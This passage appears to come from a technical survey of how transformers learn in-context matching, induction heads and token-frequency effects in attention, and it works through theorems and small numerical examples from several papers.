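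Neurons can therefore specialise even if the task doesn't require it. In the majority-vote model with perpendicular patterns, a single linear function of the mixture, its component along $p_1$ minus its component along $p_2$, already has the right sign. Lucky neurons still emerge there because of ReLU and the fixed signs of the outgoing weights. The clustered data are better evidence that specialisation is needed, because the useful direction changes between regions of the input space. But that evidence comes from a comparison with kernel methods, which differ from MLPs in other ways too. A more direct test would be to remove the specialised neurons from a trained network, or prevent them from forming, and measure how much the error rises on each kind of target.

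## How attention learns to match repeated patterns in a prompt

In the majority-vote model, $\mu_1$ always favours the positive class and $\mu_2$ the negative one, so the weights can store what each pattern means. They cannot do this if each prompt lists a few words with made-up category labels and asks for the category of one more word, because the next prompt may reverse the labels or use other words. In-context learning means solving such a task from the examples in the prompt, without changing the weights.

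In the string model of Han and Ghoshdastidar, each symbol has one attention score, so attention favours the same symbol in every input. Matching repeated patterns requires scores that depend on the query as well as the token being scored.

If the patterns are perpendicular unit vectors and $W_K^\top W_Q$ is a multiple $c$ of the identity, the attention score between two tokens is $c$ when they carry the same pattern and 0 otherwise. The value of $c$ is the same for every pattern. If the query changes from a bird to a leaf, attention moves from the bird examples to the leaf examples.

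### Tasks that change from prompt to prompt

Li and colleagues' 2024 paper on in-context learning proves that gradient descent can produce this kind of matching. Their data contain $M_1$ relevant patterns $\mu_j$, which can determine labels, and $M_2$ irrelevant patterns $\nu_k$. All patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length $\beta \ge 1$. Each input is $x = \mu_j + \kappa\nu_k$, where $\kappa$ is a random number between $-1/2$ and $1/2$.

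Each task assigns the label $+1$ to one relevant pattern and $-1$ to another, so six relevant patterns allow $6 \times 5 = 30$ tasks. Inputs with any other relevant pattern get random labels.

Each token in the prompt contains an input and its label. The vector $q$ represents the label $+1$ and $-q$ represents $-1$, while the query has zeros in place of a label:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_l & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_l & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

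The model is a one-layer transformer with a ReLU MLP, trained with hinge loss, and the query attends only to the examples. On average, a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples in a training prompt carry one of the two deciding patterns, split equally between them.

The training tasks must give every relevant pattern the label $+1$ as often as $-1$. A cycle of $M_1$ tasks that pairs $\mu_1$ against $\mu_2$, $\mu_2$ against $\mu_3$, and so on back to $\mu_1$ is enough. The model then can't predict a query's label from its pattern alone, so it has to use the labels in the prompt.

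### A prompt with three examples

Suppose that the patterns have length 1 and that the task gives $\mu_1$ the label $+1$ and $\mu_2$ the label $-1$. The query is $\mu_1 + 0.4\nu_2$, so the correct answer is $+1$. The prompt contains three examples, of which the last has a random label:

| Input | Label | Attention weight before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1 + 0.4\nu_1$ | +1 | 0.34 | 0.987 |
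| $\mu_2 + 0.4\nu_2$ | −1 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| $\mu_3 + 0.4\nu_2$ | −1 | 0.33 | 0.007 |

Suppose the query and key matrices initially multiply every input by 0.2, the largest starting value Li and colleagues allow. The scores are 0.04 for the matching example and 0.006 for the others, which share only an irrelevant pattern with the query. Attention is almost uniform, and the mixture of labels is $-0.32q$, which has the wrong sign.

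If training raises the factor to 2.24 along the relevant patterns and leaves it at 0.2 along the irrelevant ones, the matching example's score rises to 5 and the others stay near 0. The mixture of labels then becomes $0.97q$.

The MLP turns this mixture into a prediction. For example, it could use two neurons with outgoing weights $+1$ and $-1$. Both have an incoming weight of 0.3 on every relevant pattern. The positive neuron also has a weight of 1 on the label direction $q$, and the negative neuron has a weight of $-1$. Their inputs are $0.3 + 0.97 = 1.27$ and $0.3 - 0.97 = -0.67$. ReLU sets the negative neuron's output to zero, so the MLP outputs $1.27$, a correct prediction with zero hinge loss.

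If the query carries $\mu_2$ instead, the same weights attend to the second example and predict $-1$. If the prompt reverses the labels of the first two examples, attention does not change, but the prediction reverses.

### Why gradient descent favours matching

Training moves in this direction because the gradient raises an example's attention score when that example contributes more to the correct answer than the average example does. Once the MLP has begun to respond to label embeddings, examples that share the query's pattern meet this condition. In a prompt that gives the same pattern the opposite label, both the example's contribution and the error change sign, so the score still rises. Training does not consistently reinforce a general preference for $\mu_1$, because that preference helps when the query carries $\mu_1$ and hurts when it carries $\mu_2$.

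Li and colleagues show that after training, the query and key vectors have a component of order at least $\sqrt{\ln M_1}$ along their own relevant pattern. Their components along all other patterns are smaller by a factor of order $1/M_1 + 1/M_2$. The score of a matching pair is a product of two large components, so it is of order $\ln M_1$. Softmax exponentiates the score, turning $C\ln M_1$ into $M_1^C$ for a constant $C > 1$, so the attention left on all the other examples is at most of order $1/M_1^C$.

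The required number of training steps is proportional to $M_1\alpha^{-2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor and the effects of step size and pattern length. Halving $\alpha$, the share of useful examples, therefore increases the number of steps by a factor of about 1.6. The length of the training prompts must also grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and the network needs a width of order $M_1^2\ln M_1$.

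In an MLP neuron, the weights that receive the input align with the average of all the relevant patterns. The weights that receive the label align with $q$ if the neuron's outgoing weight is positive and with $-q$ if it is negative. These neurons specialise in a label, and attention determines which example supplies it. The lucky neurons of the majority-vote model instead grow towards one deciding pattern.

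### Patterns that were not in the training data

The trained model can also handle some new patterns. Each must be a combination $\mu' = k_1\mu_1 + \dots + k_{M_1}\mu_{M_1}$ with

$$k_1 + \dots + k_{M_1} \ge 1.$$

The new patterns must also have length $\beta$ and be perpendicular to each other, and new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of the old ones. Training amplifies all the relevant directions, so attention can match a combination of them as well as a single pattern.

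The condition on the sum fits how the neurons respond. The inner product of $\mu'$ with the average relevant pattern is $\beta^2/M_1$ times the sum of the coefficients, so a sum of at least 1 activates the neurons at least as strongly as the training patterns do. For example, the coefficients in $(\mu_1+\mu_2)/\sqrt{2}$ sum to 1.41, while those in $(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sqrt{2}$ sum to 0. With the two neurons above, a sum of 0 would reduce the output from 1.27 to 0.97, which has the right sign but falls just short of the margin.

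Li and colleagues tested the theory with 6 relevant and 24 irrelevant patterns. They trained the one-layer model on 6 of the 30 tasks and tested it on the other 24. They also trained a three-layer, two-head model with the GPT-2 architecture on 24 tasks. When they varied the coefficients of one new pattern, this model's classification error was below 0.01 whenever their sum was at least 1, and it rose when the sum was smaller. This agrees with the theorem's condition, although the theorem does not cover this network. The theorem shows only that the condition is sufficient, and neither the theorem nor the experiment covers patterns with components outside the directions seen in training.

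### Removing neurons

Li and colleagues also proved that the trained neurons fall into two groups. A constant fraction have combined weights of at least constant size, while the rest have weights of at most order $1/\sqrt{M_2}$. Removing all the small neurons adds at most order $1/\sqrt{M_1}$ to the error, but removing large ones that make up a fraction $R$ of all neurons causes an error of at least order $R$.

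In the experiment, about 15% of the one-layer model's neurons were small. Removing these first did little harm, but removing more neurons after them raised the error. For six patterns, $1/\sqrt{M_1}$ is about 0.41, so the theorem alone would not rule out considerable harm from removing the small neurons, and the experiment is better evidence that they were dispensable.

### When the answer is a number

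Matching does not require binary labels. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, study prompts in which each example pairs an input with the value of an unknown function $f$ at that input. The function changes from prompt to prompt. Each input carries one of $K$ patterns $v_1, \dots, v_K$, which the authors do not require to be perpendicular, and the prediction is

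$$\hat{y} = A_1 f(v_1) + \dots + A_K f(v_K),$$

where $A_k$ is the total attention weight on examples with pattern $v_k$. If the query's pattern gets 90% of the attention and has the value 3, and the other examples have the value 1, the prediction is 2.8. Raising the 90% to 95% halves the error and cuts the squared loss by three quarters.

The value matrix in this model is fixed and passes on the function values from the start, so attention can learn without other weights having to be learned first. Attention to the query's pattern rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 1, while attention to the other patterns falls more slowly and can oscillate.

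How quickly attention learns depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the function can change between inputs. If the function hardly varies, a wrong match still returns nearly the right value, so the gradients for distinguishing patterns are small. A steep function gives larger gradients but needs smaller steps. The theory therefore has separate time bounds for small and large $L$, and it excludes functions that fail to separate some pattern from all the others. It also requires prompts with at least on the order of $K^3$ examples, in which every pattern is about equally common.

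### Induction heads

In ordinary text, the example and its label are usually separate tokens. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier, a model that reads "Mrs" again could predict "Dursley". But the earlier "Dursley" token initially contains no information about the word before it, so a single attention step cannot find it by matching "Mrs".

An induction head continues repeated patterns with the help of a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information from each token into the next one. The induction head then attends to a token that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. Together, the two heads complete $[A][B]\dots[A]$ with $[B]$, whatever $A$ and $B$ are.

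Researchers at Anthropic described this circuit in 2021, in models with two attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it during the training of 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They identified induction heads by testing each head on repeated sequences of random tokens, so memorised word pairs could not explain a positive result.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, as a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer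 models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

A shared cause could explain this timing, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to let each key include part of the previous token's key, which removes the need for a separate copying head. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, because the researchers had no removal experiments for them and only about 15 snapshots of each during training.

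### How the three matrices learn

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, tracked how the circuit forms, one weight matrix at a time. Their sequences follow the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters are always followed by particular output characters, which change from sequence to sequence. Once a trigger and its output had appeared together, a two-layer transformer predicted later occurrences of the output with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

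For the detailed analysis, they froze the embeddings and several matrices at random values. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix of the form $\sum_i v_i u_i^{\top}$ can store many pairs: when it multiplies $u_i$, the result is close to $v_i$. Let $p_t$ be the embedding of position $t$, $e_k$ the input embedding of token $k$, and $o_k$ its output embedding. An induction head then needs

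$$W_K^1 = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_k e_k (R_1 e_k)^{\top}, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_k o_k (R_2 e_k)^{\top}.$$

The superscripts give the layer, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are frozen matrices that each layer applies to the tokens it attends to. $W_K^1$ makes each position attend to the previous one. $W_K^2$ matches the current token with the copies of it that the first layer made. $W_O^2$ converts the retrieved token into a prediction. It is the usual attention output matrix, not the MLP matrix that Li and colleagues call $W_O$.

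Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps can build the circuit if they update $W_O^2$, then $W_K^2$, and then $W_K^1$. Their proof covers a simplified version with a single trigger and averages over all possible data.

$W_O^2$ can learn while attention is uniform. If the correct output is $b$, $b$ must already appear in the prompt, whereas other tokens are no more common than usual. Averaged over many prompts, this difference trains $W_O^2$ to map each retrieved token to itself in the output, although predictions are still close to chance.

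A ten-token prompt illustrates how $W_K^2$ learns. Suppose the trigger $a$ occurs at positions 2 and 10, and its output $b$ at position 3. Under uniform attention, the first layer gives position $t$ the average of tokens 1 to $t$. The average at position 3 is therefore one-third $a$, while the mean of these averages over all ten positions is about one-fifth $a$. Since $W_O^2$ already favours $b$ as the answer, the gradient raises the score between the query $a$ and keys that contain $a$.

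This match is still imprecise because the copy at position 2 is half $a$ and every later position also contains some $a$. Attention spreads over all these positions, and the model tends to predict the trigger itself. The gradient for $W_K^1$ then strengthens attention to the previous position, which concentrates the copy of $a$ at position 3.

Experiments with ordinary gradient training supported this order. When Bietti and colleagues froze $W_O^2$ for the first 300 iterations, the key matrices learned nothing until it was unfrozen, whereas $W_O^2$ could learn alone. $W_K^2$ learned more easily with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ did with $W_K^2$ frozen, but training both together worked better than freezing either one. The matrices influence each other throughout joint training, so describing it as three separate steps is a simplification.

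### Why longer prompts slow the circuit down

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculated how long the same three parts take to form. Their prompts contain $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items. All weights start at zero. Because no item or direction is special in the data, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional space throughout training, however many weights the model has. In experiments, the weights grew large along only three of these dimensions, which correspond to the three matrices above.

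When only these three dimensions are trainable and the inputs are perpendicular, the output part reaches half strength after a time proportional to $N$. The matching part and then the previous-token part reach it later, each after a time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling $N$, the number of pairs, therefore makes the full circuit take about four times as long to form.

The square arises because uniform attention dilutes the signal in both layers. The second layer gives the correct label only about $1/N$ of its attention, and the first layer adds a copy of the item to that label with a weight that is also of order $1/N$. The output part depends only on the second layer's share, so it learns sooner. The proof assumes that the query always repeats the last item, but random position vectors prevent the model from memorising that location.

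### Matching several earlier tokens

The next token often depends on more than one earlier token. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyses sequences in which each token depends on a fixed set of earlier positions, such as the previous two, but the rule that determines the token from those positions changes from sequence to sequence.

In their model, each first-layer head copies a token from some distance back. A feed-forward layer has one weight $c_S$ for every small set $S$ of places and uses these weights to decide which copies to compare. The second attention layer has a single trainable number, $a$, which multiplies its scores. Once the heads copy cleanly, the score for attending to position $l$ is

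$$s_l \approx a \sum_S p_S\,[\text{the histories match at every place in } S],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $p_S$ is the share of $c_S^2$ in the sum of all such squares.

Chen and colleagues train these parts in three stages. In the first, the set of places with the highest value of an information measure outgrows all the others exponentially. The measure is higher for sets whose places help to predict the next token and lower for large sets, because exact matches on many places are rare. If all histories are equally likely and the vocabulary has 10 tokens, adding a place raises the measure only if it makes the set more than ten times as informative. The model can therefore ignore a place that affects the next token.

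In the second stage, each head needed for the selected set concentrates on its own place. In the third, $a$ grows until the second layer attends mainly to positions with a matching history. The first layer learns before the second, the reverse of what Bietti and colleagues found. However, the second layer here passes tokens directly to the output, so there is no output matrix to learn, and each head starts with a preference for its own place. The proof also imposes the order of the stages. Chen and colleagues argue that similar stages should arise naturally because the three parts learn at very different speeds, and they report similar results from training everything together.

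### A small space for many matching tasks

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the 19-dimensional result to a class of tasks that includes matching several earlier tokens and following chains of associations. In these tasks, relabelling the tokens consistently or changing the gaps between relevant passages leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient must have the same symmetry, so it can only combine a few general operations, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position".

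The weights that combine these operations form an invariant manifold, a set that the weights never leave during training once they are in it. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the manifold has 28 dimensions. The proof assumes fixed perpendicular embeddings, fixed value and output projections within attention, and gradients averaged over all data. It does not show that training moves random initial weights towards the manifold, although this happened in experiments.

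Learning in that model concentrated on four dimensions. Three form an induction head. The fourth links the current token directly to its usual successor, without using the prompt. This memorised rule learns first and then slows the induction head, because examples that it already predicts well have almost no gradient. Once it is strong, it multiplies the induction head's gradient by about

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v,$$

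where $f_r$ is the fraction of queries with rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and $f_v$ is the fraction of common tokens whose successor in the prompt differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the induction head receives only 19% of its original gradient. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long prompt multiplies the gradient by about $b$, so repetition within the prompt can partly make up for this.

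With three layers, the circuit can form in any two of them, and the initial weights determine which two. The outcome is hard to predict even in this small model. A large starting weight in one circuit sometimes helped another circuit to form, apparently by suppressing a third circuit that competed with both.

### Following a chain of matches

Some questions need more than one match. If a prompt states that $a$ leads to $b$ and $b$ leads to $c$, the model must find $b$ before it can find $c$. Musat and colleagues trained deeper transformers on such two-step tasks and found circuits that did the lookups across successive layers.

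A model that generates a chain of thought can write $b$ into the prompt and then look it up, so each step needs only one match. The 2024 analysis of parity with chain of thought shows that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient step when training supplies the correct intermediate results. This suggests that splitting a problem into steps can help gradient descent, but it is not evidence about learning to match patterns, because attention in that model learns which fixed positions to combine.

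### When most examples do not match

Trained attention should still work when most examples in the prompt lack the query's pattern, if the gap in score is large enough. The table uses the same gap of 5 as the three-example prompt and covers the worst case, where every non-matching example has the opposite label. The last column gives the attention on correct labels minus the attention on wrong ones.

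| Matching examples | Attention on them | Evidence for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 1 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 of 200 | 0.43 | −0.15 |
| 0 of 20 | 0 | −1 |

A single match outweighs 19 or even 99 opposing examples, though it would lose a majority vote over the whole prompt. It fails against 199, but a gap slightly above 5.3 would restore the correct sign. Li and colleagues' theorem applies to a given minimum fraction of matching examples, so its bound on the attention weights does not rule out this failure as matches become ever rarer.

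In experiments on milder cases, where 30% of the prompt's examples shared the query's pattern, the one-layer transformer needed fewer examples to reach a small error than logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods did. At 40% it had no significant advantage. When a smaller fraction of the examples shared the pattern, the transformer needed a longer prompt, as the theorem predicts.

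Attention can only help if the prompt contains an example that matches the query. Suppose the prompt shows only $\mu_2$ with the label $-1$, and the query contains $\mu_1$. Someone who knew that $\mu_1$ was the other deciding pattern could infer the label $+1$ by elimination, but attention retrieves only $-1$ labels. Chen and colleagues' circuit has a similar limitation, since it predicts the average of the earlier tokens when it finds no matching history.

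Matching an earlier pattern can also make a prediction worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed. The model became better at completing later occurrences of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

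## Frequent tokens, distinctive tokens and the stages of attention

In language modelling, the label is the next token. The word "the" occurs in almost every passage but seldom helps to predict which of two words comes next, whereas a rare word may determine it. In the majority-vote model, the effects of irrelevant patterns roughly cancel between the two classes. Text is less balanced because a few tokens make up a large share of both the inputs and the labels. Gradient descent can therefore favour a token because it is frequent as well as because it distinguishes between labels, and the relative influence of these two properties changes during training.

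### Distinct and common tokens

In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer without positional encodings. The last input token is the query, and it attends only to the earlier tokens. The model rescales the resulting mixture to length 1 and uses it to predict the next token. Each possible next token $n$ determines the query $m$ and has its own probabilities $P(l \mid n)$ for the earlier tokens $l$. A token is distinct if it occurs with only one next token, and common if it occurs with several.

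The theory replaces the usual weight matrices with two tables of trainable numbers. One holds the attention score $z_{ml}$ for every query and earlier token, and the other holds the output weights. Both start at zero. The inputs are so long that a token's share of the input equals its probability, which makes the total attention on all copies of token $l$

$$c_l = \frac{P(l \mid n)\,e^{z_{ml}}}{\sum_{l'} P(l' \mid n)\,e^{z_{ml'}}}.$$

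Before training, the attention a token receives is therefore proportional to its frequency. The output weights learn much faster than the attention scores because their step size is much larger. Han and Ghoshdastidar derived the need for this difference in speed in their string task, but here it is an assumption.

Tian and colleagues proved that the scores of distinct tokens rise. If there is only one common token, its score falls, but the proof needs further conditions when there are several. They call this shift from common to distinct tokens a discriminative bias. A frequency bias also favours the distinct tokens that occur most often with the query.

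### An example with "the" and "cup"

Suppose the query is "of" and the next token is "tea" or "petrol", equally often. In both cases, 80% of the earlier tokens are "the". The other 20% are "cup" before "tea" and "tank" before "petrol". With the output weights learned so far, "cup" adds 1 to the log-odds of "tea" over "petrol", "tank" subtracts 1, and "the" adds nothing because it occurs equally often with both.

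Leaving out the rescaling, the log-odds before "tea" are 0.2, so the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.55 and the error is 0.45. The gradient formula for attention scores then gives

$$\Delta z_{\text{cup}} = 0.45 \times 0.2 \times (1 - 0.2)\,\eta = 0.072\,\eta, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{the}} = 0.45 \times 0.8 \times (0 - 0.2)\,\eta = -0.072\,\eta.$$

An input before "petrol" raises the score of "tank" by the same amount and lowers the score of "the" by another $0.072\,\eta$. The score of "the" therefore falls twice as fast as either of the others rises, although "the" is four times as common as "cup" in the input. Once the score of "cup" is 3 higher than the score of "the", its share of the attention has risen from 20% to 83%.

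Now suppose that "kettle" also occurs only before "tea", but half as often as "cup". Both words identify the next token equally well. In the full model, however, a distinct token's score rises in proportion to the square of its current attention weight, so the more frequent word pulls ahead. Starting from zero scores, the quantity

$$\frac{1 - e^{-2 z_{ml}}}{P(l \mid n)^2}$$

stays equal for all the distinct tokens of one next token. By the time the score of "cup" has risen by 1, the score of "kettle" has risen by only 0.12, and "cup" gets 4.8 times as much attention instead of twice as much. The score of "kettle" can never rise by more than 0.14, however long training lasts. Attention thus drops the distinct tokens one after another, starting with the rarest.

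### Why the pattern freezes

If this process continued at full speed, a single token would end up with all the attention. Tian and colleagues found that it slows down sharply first. For a simplified case with one common token and one query, the change comes after about

$$t_0 \approx \frac{2K \ln M}{\eta_Y}$$

steps, where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ the size of the vocabulary and $\eta_Y$ the step size of the output weights. With 10 next tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a step size of 0.5, this is about 280 steps. The factor by which the leading token's advantage has grown increases like a power of $t$ before this point, but only logarithmically after it.

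The slowdown has two causes. First, the output weights fit the data better, which reduces the error. Second, the common token loses attention, so the mixtures for different next tokens overlap less and attention has less overlap left to remove. The scores keep changing, but so slowly that the attention pattern looks fixed.

The step sizes determine how concentrated attention becomes before it freezes. A larger step size for the output weights makes attention freeze sooner, leaving it spread over more tokens. In a simulation with 30 tokens, 10 were common to two next tokens and 10 were distinct to each. With equal step sizes, attention settled on the most frequent distinct tokens. Making the step size for the output weights ten times larger sped up convergence and made attention less sparse. With the Adam optimiser, different step sizes led attention to different subsets of the distinct tokens,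 which the theory does not explain.

Tian and colleagues also trained transformers with one and three layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the lowest layer became sparse and then hardly changed, even though the step size stayed the same. This supports the predicted freeze, but sparsity alone does not show that it was the distinct tokens that kept their attention.

### Removing attention from the equations

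The model in *Scan and Snap* has no hidden neurons. A follow-up paper, *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adds an MLP and a residual connection. Its main result is that attention scores can be calculated from the MLP weights, which leaves only the MLP to analyse.

Let $v_{kl}$ be neuron $k$'s incoming weight on token $l$, $g_k$ the error signal that reaches the neuron from above, and $\phi'_k$ the slope of its activation function. In the simplest version, the attention on token $l$ is $b_l = x_l e^{z_l}$ times a constant, where $x_l$ is the token's frequency in the input. The weights of different tokens then don't have to sum to one. For a given query, the gradients are

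$$\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[g_k \phi'_k b_l], \qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt} = \sum_k v_{kl}\,\mathbb{E}[g_k \phi'_k b_l].$$

The same average appears in both, so $dz_l/dt = \sum_k v_{kl}\,dv_{kl}/dt$. If all weights start at zero, this integrates to

$$z_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k v_{kl}^2.$$

A token's attention score is half the sum of the neurons' squared weights on it. If a single neuron has a weight of 2 on one token and 1 on another, their scores are 2 and 0.5, and the first gets 4.5 times as much attention as the second when they are equally frequent.

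Softmax adds a correction term and requires further assumptions about the average attention weights. In simulations that did not enforce these assumptions, the formula's predictions still correlated strongly with the actual scores. The theory also assumes fixed, perpendicular embeddings, attention scores that can change independently, and an error signal whose averages stay constant during training.

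### Linear and nonlinear neurons

For one linear neuron, substituting the formula for the scores gives

$$\frac{dv_l}{dt} = \Delta_l\,e^{v_l^2/2}, \qquad \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{v_l}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\Delta_l\,t.$$

(The paper prints $v_l/2$ inside the error function, but integrating its equation gives $v_l/\sqrt{2}$.) The number $\Delta_l$ is the average error signal on inputs that contain token $l$, multiplied by how often $l$ occurs with the query. A token with an average signal of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.1 has $\Delta_l = 0.08$, while a more common token with a signal of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.4 has only 0.04. The extreme cases are the distinct tokens of *Scan and Snap*, which have a large $\Delta_l$, and its common tokens, which have a $\Delta_l$ near zero.

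The weight on the token with the largest $\Delta_l$ becomes infinite in finite time. At that moment, a token with half its $\Delta_l$ has a weight of only 0.67 and a score of 0.23, so the token with the largest $\Delta_l$ takes all the attention. The infinite weight follows from assuming a constant error signal. In *Scan and Snap*, the signal fades as the model improves, which is why the shift in attention slows before one token has taken all of it.

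A nonlinear neuron can respond mainly to one cluster of inputs. Near that cluster, Tian and colleagues approximate its training by

$$\frac{dv_l}{dt} \propto (\mu_l - v_l)\,e^{v_l^2/2},$$

where the target $\mu_l$ is larger for tokens that occur more often with the query. Every weight now has a finite target, and weights with large targets approach them faster. For two equally frequent tokens, $a$ with a target of 3 and $b$ with a target of 2, numerical integration gives:

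| Moment | Weight on $a$ | Weight on $b$ | Attention share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| $a$ almost at its target | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3% |
| End | 3 | 2 | 8% |

Attention becomes sparse while the frequent token's weight grows, then denser as the other token's weight catches up. The actual effect is smaller than in these numbers because the derivation keeps the neuron's weight vector at length 1. Near their targets, two weights of one neuron can then differ in speed by a factor of at most $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$, so large swings in attention require larger weights or several neurons. A fixed length would also keep a linear neuron's weights finite, so in this simplified argument the nonlinearity alone does not explain the contrast with the linear case.

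Tian and colleagues suggest that the order is useful in deep networks. They consider data from a hierarchy of hidden variables, with the class label at the top and the tokens at the bottom. If the hierarchy has $L$ levels and two tokens' closest shared ancestor is $H$ levels up, one token accompanies the other with a probability of about $1 - H/L$ in the simplest case. With ten levels, that is 0.9 for an ancestor one level up and 0.5 for an ancestor five levels up. They argue qualitatively that a lower layer would first combine the closely related tokens, and higher layers could then relate those combinations. In three-layer transformers trained on such data from a small hierarchy, the best-matching neurons had a correlation of 0.99 with the lowest hidden variables and 0.81 with the next level. In one of the larger hierarchies, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.55.

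In one-layer models trained on WikiText, the spread of attention fell and then rose again, as the theory predicts. The top layers of deeper models behaved similarly, but the bottom layers did not recover in the same way. Very large step sizes left attention extremely sparse. The runs with the predicted fall and rise had the lowest validation loss. In training snapshots of the language models OPT and Pythia, the pattern was weaker in the attention weights and clearer in the number of directions the MLP matrices effectively used. That number fell and then rose in the top layers but only fell in the bottom ones.

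### Condensation and the most frequent token

Both theories by Tian and colleagues treat the embeddings as fixed. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) train the embeddings along with everything else, and the most frequent token then attracts attention even from queries to which it is irrelevant.

The data come from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. With probability $\lambda$ the current token repeats, and otherwise the next token is a random draw from fixed frequencies $\pi$. The label-relevant token is therefore the current one, and a query should attend to copies of itself. Suppose there are four tokens with frequencies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The model has one attention layer between an embedding matrix and an output matrix, and all weights start random and very small.

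When the weights are near zero, the gradients of the embedding and output matrices depend only on the token frequencies $\pi$. All the embeddings grow along one direction, with lengths proportional to $\pi$, here in the ratio 7:1:1:1. The output matrix learns to map this direction to the differences $\pi_i - 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens. These differences are 0.45 for the frequent token and −0.15 for the others. This alignment to a single direction is called condensation, and a matrix with only one direction has rank one.

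As in the earlier models that start from zero, the attention gradient vanishes at the origin, here because it contains the product of the embedding and output matrices. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) had found the same separation in a binary classifier with an MLP. At small weights, the leading part of the classifier's loss contains the value and MLP matrices but not the query and key matrices.

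Condensation takes the model close to a point where it predicts the overall frequencies $\pi$ whatever the current token is. The embedding and output matrices are stable there, but attention is not. The linearised equations for the query and key matrices are

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top} W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top} W_Q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the shared direction of the embeddings and $c$ is positive. Each matrix drives the other, so both grow exponentially along $\alpha$. The score between query $i$ and token $j$ becomes proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j$, which is largest for the most frequent token whatever the query.

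Attending more to the frequent token improves the prediction only when that token is also the current one. The effect is then proportional to $\pi_i - \sum_j \pi_j^2 = 0.7 - 0.52 = 0.18$. For each rare query the same expression is $0.1 - 0.52 = -0.42$, so more attention to the frequent token makes the prediction worse. But the embeddings all lie on one line, so attention cannot change independently for each query. The queries' gradients add up, weighted by how often each query occurs and by the length of its embedding. The frequent query contributes $0.7^2 \times 0.18 = 0.088$, which outweighs the three rare ones' combined contribution of $3 \times 0.1^2 \times (-0.42) = -0.013$.

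At first, the frequent token gets 70% of every query's attention because it makes up 70% of the context. If the rare queries' scores for it rise 1.2 above their scores for other tokens, it gets 89% of their attention, and a rare query's attention to copies of itself falls from 10% to 4%.

### Dilution and the next cycle

As attention grows, it also changes the embeddings. Chen and colleagues proved that a weighted difference between the frequent token's embedding and the others' then grows exponentially, so the two cannot both grow or both shrink. In their experiments, the rare tokens' embeddings shrank. A query's scores are proportional to the length of its embedding, so this shrinking reduces a rare query's preference for the frequent token, while the frequent token still attends to itself. In the example, if the rare embeddings shrink from 0.1 to 0.02 and nothing else changes, their attention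 on the frequent token falls back from 89% to 75%.

The model now distinguishes one token from the rest, but it treats the rare tokens alike. If their frequencies are exactly equal, training can get stuck at a point where all the driving gradients vanish. A small difference in frequency prevents this. In a three-token case, Chen and colleagues set the frequencies of the two rare tokens at $\pm\delta$ from their average. A new embedding direction then grows at a rate of order $\delta$, whereas any instability along the old direction is of order $\delta^2$ at most. With $\delta = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, the new direction grows about a hundred times faster. This new direction lets the model separate the rare tokens, and the same sequence of focus and dilution can begin again among them.

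The first test used four tokens with frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. Between steps 350 and 550, all queries gave the most frequent token more attention, then the other queries gave it less. The embeddings grew together along one line, the rare tokens' embeddings shrank, and new directions appeared. The sequence then repeated with the second most frequent token. These runs used Adam and 20-token inputs, whereas the theorems assume gradient flow and very long inputs, so the agreement is about the order of the stages and not their predicted speeds.

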